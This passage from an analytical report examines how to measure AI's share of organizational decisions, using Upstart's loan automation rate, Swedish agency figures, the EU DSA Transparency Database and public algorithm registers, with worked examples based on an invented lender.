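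What Upstart counts as "end to end" depends on the product. For personal loans, it runs from the applicant's rate request until the money is paid out. For car loans and home-equity lines of credit, it stops at approval, because some local rules and outside parties require a person to act before funding. A home-equity line can therefore count as fully automated even if someone had to work on it after approval. The definition's words "by the Company" exclude anything done by a bank's or car dealer's employees. Upstart also leaves out its revolving credit product, Cash Line, reasoning that repeated draws on an approved line do not represent additional automation. The same exclusion makes sense when estimating AI's share of decisions, as long as nobody reassesses the borrower at each draw.

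The 91% covers only loans that borrowers took out, which is the main reason not to read it as AI's share of the lending decisions on the platform. Upstart also publishes a conversion rate, which is the number of loans divided by the number of rate requests it believes to be legitimate. This rate, which also excludes Cash Line, was 19.7% in the same quarter. Roughly 197 of every 1,000 requests therefore led to a loan. About 179 of those loans were fully automated and 18 were not. The automation rate leaves out the other 803 requests.

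Some of the 803 applicants received an offer and went no further, and others were refused. Many of the refusals came from fixed rules rather than AI. According to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), each lender sets "hard" criteria, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum ratio of debt to income, and the platform rejects applicants who fail any of them before the underwriting model runs. Most credit denials on the platform come from these criteria.

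Upstart's published rates do not show how the 803 divide between refusals and unused offers. Here are two invented splits, both consistent with the published figures, on the assumption that no employee had any part in the 803:

| Outcome of 1,000 rate inquiries | What settled it | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan made, fully automated | AI model | 179 | 179 |
| Loan made, staff involved | Model, staff or both | 18 | 18 |
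| Refused under a lender's hard criteria | Fixed rules | 350 | 650 |
| Refused after the model's assessment | AI model | 153 | 53 |
| Offer made but not taken up | AI model | 300 | 100 |
| AI share, counting only decisions with no human input | | 63% | 33% |

The automation rate for loans is 91% in both columns. The AI share could range from 18%, if the fixed rules turned away all 803, to 98%, if all 803 received offers from the model. Leaving fixed-rule refusals out of the denominator brings the AI shares for the two splits closer together, at 97% and 95%. Nearly all of the uncertainty is therefore about how many people the fixed rules turned away, which Upstart could presumably count from its own logs.

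Upstart plans to stop publishing its conversion rate from the first quarter of 2027 because it has decided that the rate no longer reflects its performance well. This would make even this rough calculation harder, since outsiders could no longer use the filings to work out how many inquiries there were for each loan.

### Hard cases, large loans and appeals

The 91% is an average over very different products. Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that just over a quarter of home loans were fully automated in the first quarter of 2026. These are the largest loans on the platform. Home-equity lines start at $26,000 and personal loans at $200, but each loan counts once in the rate. An automation rate weighted by loan amount would probably be lower than 91%, because people handle a larger share of the big loans.

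The AI share also depends on what employees do in the remaining 9% of loans. An employee might decide whether to lend, or might only confirm that a payslip is genuine after the model has assessed the applicant. In the second case, the model arguably made the credit decision, so the loan belongs in the AI share unless the counting rule requires that no employee touched the file. Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without the log, which records the step the employee carried out.

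The rate also leaves out most decisions on appeals. If an employee upholds a refusal, no loan results, so neither the numerator nor the denominator changes. If the employee reverses it, the loan would presumably be added to the denominator as not automated, but the original automated refusal would still not be counted.

The loan decisions Upstart reports could also be attributed to its lenders, which control their own lending programs. Three of them originated 83% of the loans on the platform in 2025. If one of those banks published its own AI share, it could reasonably include the same loans. Adding its count to Upstart's would then count each of those loans twice, much as counting both a SCHUFA score and the bank's refusal would count one decision twice.

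### Swedish agencies in 2019

Public agencies can automate most of their decisions without AI. The Swedish National Audit Office surveyed government agencies for *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) and received answers from 13. They made 148 million decisions about individuals and companies in 2019. Automated processes handled 137 million of these, and 121 million were fully automated. None of the agencies used AI to make decisions.

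| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions handled in automated processes | 137 million ÷ 148 million | 93% |
| Fully automated decisions | 121 million ÷ 148 million | 82% |
| Fully automated, within automated processes only | 121 million ÷ 137 million | 88% |
| AI share | 0 ÷ 148 million | 0% |

An official could truthfully quote 93% to stress how far automation had gone. But 82% is closest to the definition used for the imaginary lender, since the 16 million decisions that make up the difference between the two totals presumably involved a case officer at some point. The software applied rules that officials had translated from legislation into code, as Swedish agencies had been doing since the 1970s.

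These totals mostly describe mass administration. Three agencies, responsible for social insurance, tax and transport, accounted for 80% of the automated decisions. The auditors closely examined three procedures: parental benefit, income tax for individuals and learner's permits for drivers. They found that the agencies checked the correctness of fully automated decisions only to a limited extent. Some automated decisions had no clear, readable documentation, so an analyst might have trouble checking how individual decisions were classified.

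An overall automation rate also does not show whether an organization automates approvals and refusals at different rates. If a benefits office grants 90% of claims, automates 90% of those approvals and leaves every refusal to a case officer, it would report an automation rate of 81%, even though software refused no one. Another office could report the same rate with software issuing every refusal. Separate rates for approvals and refusals would show this difference, which matters to applicants.

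The 2019 figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the zero in particular should not be treated as current. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate concluded in its report 2026:1 that the Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, could automate more steps, but that the way the benefit rules are written, a shortage of reliable digital information and the upkeep of old computer systems limit more extensive automation. The agency raised no objections in its reply, *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen* (2026). The first two limits affect which cases software can decide, so an agency's automated cases are likely to be the ones with clear rules and good data, and its automation rate is a poor guide to its other cases.

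Rates for individual benefits are more useful to an analyst than an agency-wide total, which a single high-volume benefit can dominate. Försäkringskassan's *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026) has separate sections on machine handling for benefits such as housing supplements and EU family benefits.

### How a rate rises without new AI

Upstart's automation rate was about 70% when the company went public in December 2020 and 91% in 2025. The company attributes the increase largely to changes that eliminated manual work. These included more accurate models for verifying applicants and detecting fraud, which let AI take over some checks, and the removal of procedures that Upstart judged inefficient or unnecessary. Upstart's underwriting model dates back to at least 2014, so AI's share of the decisions about whom to lend to may have changed by much less than 21 points.

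Removing steps can greatly raise the straight-through rate, even if the company buys no software and leaves the remaining steps unchanged. In the ten-step process where each step needs a person 2% of the time, removing five steps raises the rate from 82% to 0.98⁵, or 90%.

Checking fewer cases by hand also raises an agency's automation rate, because every risky case that it stops sending to a case officer becomes a fully automated decision. The number of undetected mistakes quite possibly rises too. The Swedish National Audit Office found that the three agencies' manual checks of cases with a high risk of fraud or error were inadequate, and warned that the agencies may too often have given such checks too low a priority. A higher rate is sometimes justified, however, and the same auditors advised the Transport Agency to consider automating more of its decisions on learner's permits.

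A lender can also raise its automation rate by turning difficult applicants away. Of Upstart's 197 loans from 1,000 inquiries, 18 involved staff. If a lender with the same figures began refusing everyone whose documents needed a manual check, those 18 loans would drop out of the total, and its rate would rise from 179 out of 197 (91%) to 179 out of 179 (100%). The software would still be handling the same 179 loans. The only new automated decisions would be 18 refusals under a fixed rule, which the rate does not count.

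Changes in the mix of cases can raise or lower the automation rate. Suppose a lender automates 93% of its personal loans and 30% of its home loans. If home loans make up 3% of all its loans, its overall rate is 91%. If they grow to 10%, the rate falls to 87%, even though the lender handles each type of loan as it did before. Upstart warns investors that its own automation rate may fluctuate with the mix of loans. To remove this effect, an analyst comparing two years should calculate the rate for each product, then combine the rates using the same mix for both years.

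### How AI takes over decisions without changing the rate

Upstart's early models relied mainly on logistic regression, while its more recent ones include neural networks. If an analyst does not count logistic regression as AI, this change would have sharply raised the share of decisions attributed to AI without changing the automation rate.

Advice to staff is harder to detect, because a person still completes each case. In some Swedish municipalities, a software robot carries out part of the investigation when someone applies for social assistance, a means-tested benefit. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes how the robot then proposes a decision, which social workers may review. Robots of this type usually follow fixed rules. If social workers confirmed every proposal both before and after a municipality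 replaced its robot with an AI model, its rate of fully automated decisions would stay at zero.

The imaginary lender, with its 80% automation rate, shows how large the error can be. Suppose clerks had decided the other 2,000 applications by themselves a year earlier, and the lender then introduced AI recommendations for 1,200 of them. The automation rate would stay at 80%, but the AI share could rise from 25% to as much as 37%.

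An automation rate can fall as AI becomes more influential. *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom offentlig förvaltning* (Hentschel Lund, 2024), a law student's thesis, describes how Försäkringskassan uses machine-learned tools to review claims from parents who stay home with a sick child and to flag possible fraud for staff. The tools do not refuse claims, so a count of final decisions would attribute those cases to people. If a benefits office paid 900 of every 1,000 claims automatically and then installed an AI model that picked 100 of those 900 for case officers to examine, its automation rate would drop from 90% to 80%.

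## The EU database of content moderation decisions

European Union law requires online platforms to state, for each post, account or product listing they restrict, whether they automated the decision. This gives them less freedom over what they report than Upstart, which chose the loans its automation rate would cover. The platforms' statements form a public record of billions of decisions. But platforms interpret the automation labels differently, and several have given contradictory accounts of how much they automate.

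### What platforms have to file

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires companies that host users' content to send the user a statement of reasons whenever they restrict that content for being illegal or for breaking the company's terms. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, restrictions include removing a post, blocking access to it, and demoting it so that fewer people see it.

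Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this duty covers social networks, marketplaces and app stores, but not other hosting services such as cloud storage. The database does not contain the restricted content itself, so researchers cannot use it to judge whether a decision was right.

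The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields in each statement. These matter most for measuring automation:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Automated detection | Yes, no |
| Automated decision | Fully automated, partially automated, not automated |
| Source | A notice of illegal content, a trusted flagger's notice, another notification, the platform's own initiative |
| Content date | The day the user posted the content |
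| Application date | The day the restriction began |

Platforms must fill in both automation fields, one for detection and one for the decision. Keeping them separate is useful because software may find a post that a moderator then removes, or remove a post that a user reported. An estimate of who decides should use the decision field, because automated detection is closer to the AI model's flags at If P&C, which were only recommendations.

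Neither field records whether the software was an AI model. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) notes that platforms mostly find terrorist and copyrighted material by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching applies a fixed rule, while other systems use trained models to predict whether a post breaks the platform's rules. A platform can label a decision "fully automated" in both cases, so the database can at best give an automation rate.

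On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. That is about 21 million statements a day, so a week's statements roughly equal the Swedish agencies' decisions for all of 2019.

### Eight platforms and their own reports

Platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals for a period instead of individual decisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required them to collect the data for these reports on a common template since July 2025. The largest platforms' first reports on this template cover the second half of 2025.

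Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared those reports with all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms sent to the database in the same six months. The two sources should describe the same activity. For several platforms, they do not:

| Platform | Statements in the database | Label in the database | The platform's own report |
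|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated | Fairly similar automated share |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partially automated | Very high levels of solely automated moderation |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all not automated | Almost 21 million actions on its own initiative, none of them in the database |

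The common template may cause some of these contradictions. It has platforms report the number of measures taken solely by automated means and the number not taken by automated means, with no category in between. A decision labeled "partially automated" in the database therefore has no obvious place in the report.

One column of the template is also ambiguous. Its heading covers measures taken after *detection* by solely automated means, but its instructions cover measures taken solely using automated means. If software finds a post and a moderator removes it, the removal fits the heading but not the instructions.

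Pinterest's labels are the most puzzling. It filed about 920,000 statements a day and marked almost all of them as involving manual detection and a partially automated decision. One possible explanation, which Trujillo and colleagues do not discuss, is that a moderator judges one image and software then removes every copy. If there are 5,000 copies, Pinterest could reasonably say either that a person found the image and software helped apply the decision, or that software alone removed 5,000 pins. On the four-step scale of human input, the first removal is a person's own decision and the other 5,000 had no human input, because nobody looked at those copies.

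X reported that people handled practically all its cases on the same day that users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Data from other platforms support their doubt, since Papaevangelou and Votta found that manual moderation usually went with longer delays. In France, for example, where TikTok detected more of the content manually, its median delay was over 30 days. X may have automated the decisions or entered the wrong dates. Either way, the label alone is not enough reason to count them as human decisions.

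YouTube's advertisements show that two sources can agree on how many decisions a company made and still disagree on how it made them. The database has 48.98 million actions against advertisements that broke YouTube's terms, and YouTube's report has 48.25 million. To compare the automated shares, Trujillo and colleagues used Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

*h* = |2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂|

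Cohen's h runs from 0, when the two proportions are equal, to π, when one is 0% and the other is 100%. For YouTube's advertisements it was 1.5, which means the two shares differed by between 46 and 68 percentage points, depending on their values.

The size of that gap is uncertain, because the same method gives an odd result for Pinterest. For this comparison, Trujillo and colleagues counted partially automated decisions in the database as automated. That should have brought Pinterest's share there to about 99%, close to the very high share in its report, yet Pinterest had the largest gap. They do not explain why. The label counts in the table above do not depend on this calculation.

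### How far a label can move the rate

For the same moderation decisions, Pinterest's automation rate is at most 1% if only fully automated decisions count, and at least 99% if partially automated ones count too.

The labels also greatly affect the combined rate for all eight platforms. TikTok's fully automated decisions make up 24% of the 630 million statements, Facebook and Instagram account for another 38%, and Pinterest's partially automated decisions for 27%. Relabelling the Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest decisions as fully automated would raise the combined rate from at least 24% to at least 89%. That is an extreme case, since moderators at Facebook and Instagram surely decided some of theirs, though the database cannot show how many.

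The label "partially automated" also does not distinguish approval from review. An analyst should therefore publish a separate total for each of the three labels, so that readers can decide whether to count partially automated decisions as automated or not.

### One company can dominate the total

A further problem with the 43% on the front page is that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, nearly all of them for product listings it does not accept, according to Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a blog post about processing the data. The post is not an ideal source, and its figure of about two billion statements a month is roughly three times the rate on the front page.

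Still, the claim about Google Shopping fits other evidence. The eight social media platforms filed 630 million statements in half a year, about a sixth of the total that the database's front page shows for a later period of similar length. Two of the three most reported violations on that page are unsafe or prohibited products and breaches of consumer information rules, which are mainly problems for shops.

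Suppose one company files 70% of the statements. An overall automation rate of 43% could then mean that this company automates 61% of its decisions and the other platforms automate none, or that it automates 19% and the others automate all of theirs. An analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the other 366 platforms from the overall rate. The analyst can report a separate rate for each platform, or weight the platforms so that one filer does not dominate.

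The combined rate can also change when the platforms' shares of the statements change, just as Upstart's rate can change with its mix of loans. From September 2023 to January 2024, TikTok filed 54% of the statements from the same eight social media platforms, according to Papaevangelou and Votta. In the second half of 2025, it filed 27%. If TikTok had fully automated 91% of its decisions in both periods, its contribution to the combined rate would have fallen from 49 percentage points to 24.

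### Statements that are missing or late

Most of the decisions in the database are ones that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms. For some platforms, the number of these is far lower than in their own reports:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
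| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

In total, the reports list 794 million actions and the database 625 million. The missing actions could change a platform's automation rate considerably. TikTok's report lists about 90 million more actions than the database. TikTok's rate would be 60% instead of 91% if people had decided all of those, and 94% if software had. The true figure is probably close to 91%, because the automated share in TikTok's report is fairly similar, but few platforms offer this reassurance.

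Advertisements make up 94% of YouTube's statements in the database but only about 62% of the own-initiative actions in its reports. Anyone who calculated YouTube's automation rate from the database would mostly be measuring how it checks advertisements, though they probably wanted to know about videos and comments.

Late filing can also distort trends. The DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the six months, and Pinterest filed nothing for 16 days in October. An analyst who grouped statements by filing date would see automation fall when TikTok stopped filing and jump when it caught up. Grouping them by application date avoids this, provided the analyst waits for late statements.

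Waiting too long is also a mistake, because the Commission moves the daily files from its download page to an archive after 18 months. Its dashboard keeps summary statistics for five years, but these are less useful for reclassifying individual decisions.

### Posts that stay up

The database covers only restrictions. When a moderator examines a reported post and leaves it up, the platform has made a decision but files no statement. The same is true when software scans a post and does nothing.

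This can raise or lower the automation rate. Suppose a platform's software scans 200,000 posts. It removes 400 by itself and sends 1,600 to moderators, who remove 600 and leave 1,000 up. The other 198,000 posts stay up without anyone looking at them.

| Decisions counted | Fully automated | Total | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions only, as in the database | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Restrictions and posts that moderators cleared | 400 | 2,000 | 20% |
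| Every post that the software scanned | 198,400 | 200,000 | 99% |

The last row fits the definition of a decision because the software could have removed any of the posts. But nearly all of them were presumably harmless, so the 99% figure is a poor measure of who settles the doubtful cases. The 20% figure is a better measure, but calculating it requires records of the posts that moderators cleared.

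Facebook's report gives some idea of how many decisions of this kind there are. It says Facebook's automated systems have 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the systems flagged. A system that misses almost half of the rule-breaking items can have near-perfect accuracy only if nearly everything it scans follows the rules. If Facebook measured all three figures on its ordinary mix of content and rounded accuracy to the nearest percentage point, its systems left at least 180 items alone for each one they flagged.

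The transparency reports partly fill the gap. Under the common template, platforms must state how many notices of illegal content they received and how many they processed solely by automated means. Some notices lead to no action, so these figures should include some decisions to leave content up. They do not cover posts that software flagged and moderators then cleared.

### Why the database is still worth using

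Researchers noticed many of these problems early. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023, and *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) made the first systematic comparison with platforms' reports. Two early contradictions remain unresolved under the common template. Facebook and Instagram reported full automation of both detection and decisions, but their statements in the database did not show full automation. X filed 466,000 statements but reported more than 2 million actions for the same period.

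Platforms fill in the database themselves and nobody audits the entries, which is an obvious objection to using it. Kaushal and colleagues warned that a platform might use it mainly to look compliant, and a company that files millions of neatly formatted statements can seem more open than it is.

The database is still better than what researchers had before, which was mostly totals covering six months or more, and they had to accept whatever definition of automation the platform had used. With a record for each decision, they can recalculate the automation rate using their own definition, separate advertisements from users' posts, and check whether supposedly manual decisions happened implausibly fast. Papaevangelou and Votta defend the database on similar grounds, pointing out that it exposed X's contradictory claims, which the Commission may now use in its proceedings against the company.

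Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission define solely, partially and non-automated moderation more precisely, and that software check each transparency report for errors before publication. These checks mainly concern format, so a report could pass them and still contradict the database. The Commission could add a simple comparison of the two sources, which would have shown that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their 237 million statements in the database as fully automated.

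## Registers of decision rights and automated systems

The EU database leaves out decisions to keep posts up, but researchers know these are missing because every platform makes them. In a bank or ministry, an analyst may not know which kinds of decision to look for. Logs contain only what someone configured a system to record, so they cannot provide a full list of the decisions an organization makes. A decision-rights register comes closer because it lists which role, person or system may make each kind of decision, whether or not software records the result.

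### Documents inside the organization

An analyst will often have to build the register from documents that serve other purposes. The delegation-of-authority schedule is a good place to start. In it, a board passes its powers to particular roles, usually with a limit on the amounts involved. The imaginary lender's schedule might include these lines:

| Decision | Who may make it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
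| Grant or refuse a personal loan | Loan officer | $25,000 |
| Grant or refuse a personal loan | Credit manager | $100,000 |
| Grant a payment holiday | Collections officer | Three months |
| Write off a debt | Finance director | $50,000 |

This schedule helps identify the kinds of decisions the lender makes, including payment holidays and write-offs, which an analyst using only the loan log would have missed. It is less useful for identifying who or what makes those decisions, because it omits the software that decides most of the lender's loan applications.

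A responsibility matrix is a grid of tasks and roles. The common RACI version marks each role as responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted or informed. For loan refusals, the loan officer might be responsible and the head of credit accountable. Neither label shows who or what made the decision, because the officer may only carry out a model's output and the head of credit may never see the application.

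Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, gives more detail. A DMN diagram shows each decision, the data it needs and the other decisions it depends on. The logic of a decision often takes the form of a table, with a "hit policy" for cases that fit more than one row. Under the "first" policy, the topmost matching row applies. A simplified table for the lender might look like this:

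| Row | Debts as a share of income | Credit history | Model's probability of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 50% | Any | Any | Refuse |
| 2 | Any | None | Any | Loan officer decides |
| 3 | Any | Some | Under 4% | Grant |
| 4 | Any | Some | Over 15% | Refuse |
| 5 | Any | Some | 4% to 15% | Clerk receives a recommendation |

Row 1 is a fixed rule, while the AI model determines the outcome in rows 3 and 4. If the log records which row matched each application, the analyst can count decisions by actor type without guessing from account names. DMN also has optional fields for a decision's owner and its maker, but both are meant to name a part of the organization, so the credit model does not fit easily into either.

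A DMN table that software runs directly shows what the system does, while one drawn only as documentation shows what the system was meant to do.

### Public registers

Outsiders seldom see these internal documents, but several governments publish lists of the automated systems their agencies use. Recent counts come from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) for the Netherlands, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* for the UK, Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) for the US, and *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025):

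| Register | Date | Organizations | Entries | Entries per organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | June 2026 | 513 | 1,450 | 3 |
| UK | Undated | 73 | 136 | 2 |
| US | 2025 inventory | 56 | 3,611 | 64 |
| Canada | Late 2025 | 42 | Over 400 | 10 |

The last column probably depends more on the size of the organizations and the rules on what to list than on how much they automate. The Dutch figure, for instance, includes many small municipalities, and some of the 513 organizations have joined the register but published nothing.

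The Dutch government told parliament that its register had only 675 entries on 1 January 2025. The increase since then doesn't show that automation grew, because departments had promised to register systems they were already using. The register still has large gaps. Amsterdam has 69 entries, but Maastricht and Zwolle have none, and only two of the 25 regional health services have any. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported in 2025 that the tax administration had 84 "impactful" algorithms and had dealt with 39 of them, which led to 35 entries because it grouped some together.

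The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, found in 2024 that government bodies rated 30 of their AI systems as high-risk. It warned that they have an incentive to choose a lower rating to avoid the EU AI Act's strict requirements. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, have cited the court as finding that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the register. That figure may describe some other group, since one system out of 30 would be 3% and two would be 7%. The register now has 41 high-risk entries. But *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek*, an October 2026 article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities, still described registrations as incomplete and purchased algorithms as a blind spot.

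Entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register have a field for human intervention, but one answer has to cover every case. In one entry, cameras read the number plates of vehicles entering a restricted area, and software checks whether each vehicle has permission. The software sends a picture to a person only when a vehicle lacks permission. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles lacked permission, 98% of the decisions would have no human input, even though the entry correctly says that a person is involved.

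The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) has a section on human decisions and review, so its records are more informative than a simple list. The records cover tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). They could therefore include a chatbot that only answers questions. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) put the number of records at 59 in May 2025, and it has since more than doubled.

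According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the British government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover the departments' associated public bodies or unidentified tools. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions for information that could, for example, harm law enforcement or help people game a process.

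The growth of the US inventory depends on which count is used for 2024. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses, but the White House Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133, which would make the rise 69%. Of those 2,133 uses, 351, or about one in six, affected people's rights or safety. Under the current rules, a use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a significant decision, with or without human oversight, so the label does not show whether a person made the decision.

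OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report their uses of off-the-shelf commercial AI together instead of individually. For these products, the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* gives estimated numbers of licences, which don't measure how many decisions the products are used for, if any. GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that the Defense Department is exempt from some of the public reporting. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO told 15 to add missing information to their inventories and bring them into line with guidance.

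The Government of Canada assembled the early version of its register from existing documents, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. It includes systems that are no longer in use, so an analyst should check each entry's status before counting it. A second version is due by the end of 2026. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) says the register would cover data, training, accountability and bias, among other things, but does not mention human review.

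In 2024, a researcher's database listed hundreds of uses of AI by Canada's federal government, while the official register of impact assessments had 18 entries (CTV News, *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*). The government said its register covered only uses with a direct impact on people or businesses. The register might be the better source for estimating who makes decisions about individual cases, if it were complete.

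### Australia's duty to disclose kinds of decisions

From 10 December 2026, Australia will require companies and agencies to publish something closer to a list of decisions. Organizations under the country's Privacy Act must add information to their privacy policies if computer programs use personal information in decisions that could significantly affect someone. According to *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, they must list both the kinds of decision that programs make alone and the kinds in which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision.

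The duty applies even when a human reviews the decision. The guidance gives the example of a loan officer who relies heavily on a program's risk score and almost always follows its recommendation. Refusing or failing to make a decision also counts as a decision, so the duty could cover some choices that leave no event in a log.

If the imaginary lender were Australian, personal loans would belong in both groups, because software decides most applications alone and recommends an outcome for some of the others. The policy would not have to include the number of applications in each group. It also would not have to distinguish fixed rules from AI models, because even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count as a computer program, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. Organizations may also group similar decisions together and leave out commercially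 confidential details.

Compliance may be patchy at first, judging by an older duty on Australian agencies to publish how they make decisions. In October 2025, the regulator, OAIC, searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions for its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. Outside evidence suggested that two more probably did, but there was none for the other 17. The disclosure rate among agencies that automate decisions could therefore be from 17% (4 of 23) to 67% (4 of 6). The regulator stresses that authority to automate is not evidence of use.

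### Matching the register to the logs

Once the analyst has a register, from whatever source, the comparison with the logs has four steps:

1. List each kind of decision in the register, the role or system that may make it, and the dates when the entry applied.
2. For each kind, find the logged activity that settles the outcome, and count the decisions by actor type.
3. Look through the rest of the logs for other activities that settle an outcome, and ask staff what they are.
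4. Sort the kinds of decision into those that are registered and logged, registered but unlogged, and logged but unregistered.

Suppose the lender's logs also show an account called limit_svc cutting customers' overdraft limits. Staff explain that an AI model chooses the cuts without human input, and that nobody added it to the register. Payment holidays have the opposite problem. They are in the schedule, but collections officers agree them by phone and record them only in free-text notes. Counting only decisions that AI makes without human input, the estimate changes as the analyst adds each group:

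| Group added | Example | Decisions | Made by AI | AI share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and logged | Personal loans | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% |
| Logged but unregistered | Overdraft cuts | 4,000 | 4,000 | 46% |
| Registered but unlogged | Payment holidays | 2,000 (a guess) | 0 | 41% |

An analyst who used the register to choose which logs to examine would have estimated the share at 25%. The number of payment holidays has to come from another source, perhaps a sample of how staff spend their time. If there were 5,000 payment holidays instead of 2,000, the share would be 34%.

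If a kind of decision in the register has no log, perhaps nobody made one that year, so the analyst should ask whether anyone did before estimating how many were made. A logged activity with no register entry may be a task rather than a decision, or a decision that someone made without the authority to do so.

Some kinds of decision will be in neither the register nor the logs, and a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations can give a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the register contains 30 kinds, the logs contain 24, and 18 are in both. The register then covers 18 of the 24 logged kinds, or 75%. If it also covers 75% of the unlogged kinds, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 kinds in total. The two sources together contain 36, so four are missing from both. The true number missing is probably higher, because formal, routine decisions are more likely than informal ones to be in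 both sources. The method also counts kinds of decision rather than individual decisions, and one missing kind could contain most of the organization's decisions.

### Why counting systems is not counting decisions

One registered system may decide ten cases a year or ten million, so AI's share of registered systems can differ widely from its share of decisions. Suppose the lender registers its rule engine, its credit model, an AI tool that sorts letters and an AI chatbot that answers customers' questions. AI then makes up 75% of the registered systems but makes 25% of the loan decisions, because the letter sorter and the chatbot don't decide applications. An AI register for the Swedish agencies' decisions in 2019 would have been empty, even though software made 121 million decisions that year.

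The number of entries also depends on how an organization groups its systems. One of Amsterdam's entries in the Algorithm Register gives an overview of several kinds of shape recognition, including software that detects waste. Splitting it into separate entries would increase the total without changing any decision.

Registers would be much more useful with a yearly number of decisions for each system. The UK's template comes close because it covers the frequency and scale of use. Even a rough figure would help an analyst decide which systems' logs to request first.

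### How registers go out of date

A register entry that was correct when written can be wrong a year later. The Australian regulator's AI statement used to say that it did not use AI for any of its functions. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* shows that the regulator rewrote the statement on 23 October 2026 to disclose uses such as summarizing and case management, though it ruled out using AI to make statutory or administrative decisions. An analyst who relied on the September version would have recorded no AI use, and the date of the new wording does not establish when the use began.

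Replacing software can also make an entry wrong. The Dutch agriculture ministry (Ministerie van LVVN) expects its number of impactful algorithms to change, partly because of technical redesigns. A supplier might replace a fixed matching rule with a trained model in a routine update, and the customer might not realize that its register needs changing.

Real authority can move between people and a model without any change to the software. If the lender's clerks read every application in January but by June approve the model's recommendations without reading the applications, real authority has passed to the model, while the schedule still names the loan officer. Authority can also return to people without anyone updating the register, for instance if a manager responds to complaints by telling staff to check every automated refusal.

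The analyst can look for some of these shifts by calculating how often each month the account in the log belongs to the role named in the register. The lender's schedule requires a credit manager to approve loans above $25,000. If loan officers granted 10 of the 200 such loans in March and 150 of 200 in September, either they were exceeding their authority or someone had raised the limit without updating the schedule. In both cases, the estimate should use the log to identify who acted. But this check would not detect the clerks who stopped reading, because their accounts still match the schedule.

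## Decisions made by changing rules, settings and models

Suppose the imaginary lender lowers its limit on applicants' debts from 50% of income to 45%. The change doesn't decide any individual application, so the loan log has no entry for it. Over the following months, the log records many refusals by the rule engine under the new limit. Each looks like a separate decision, although whoever changed the limit settled them all in advance.

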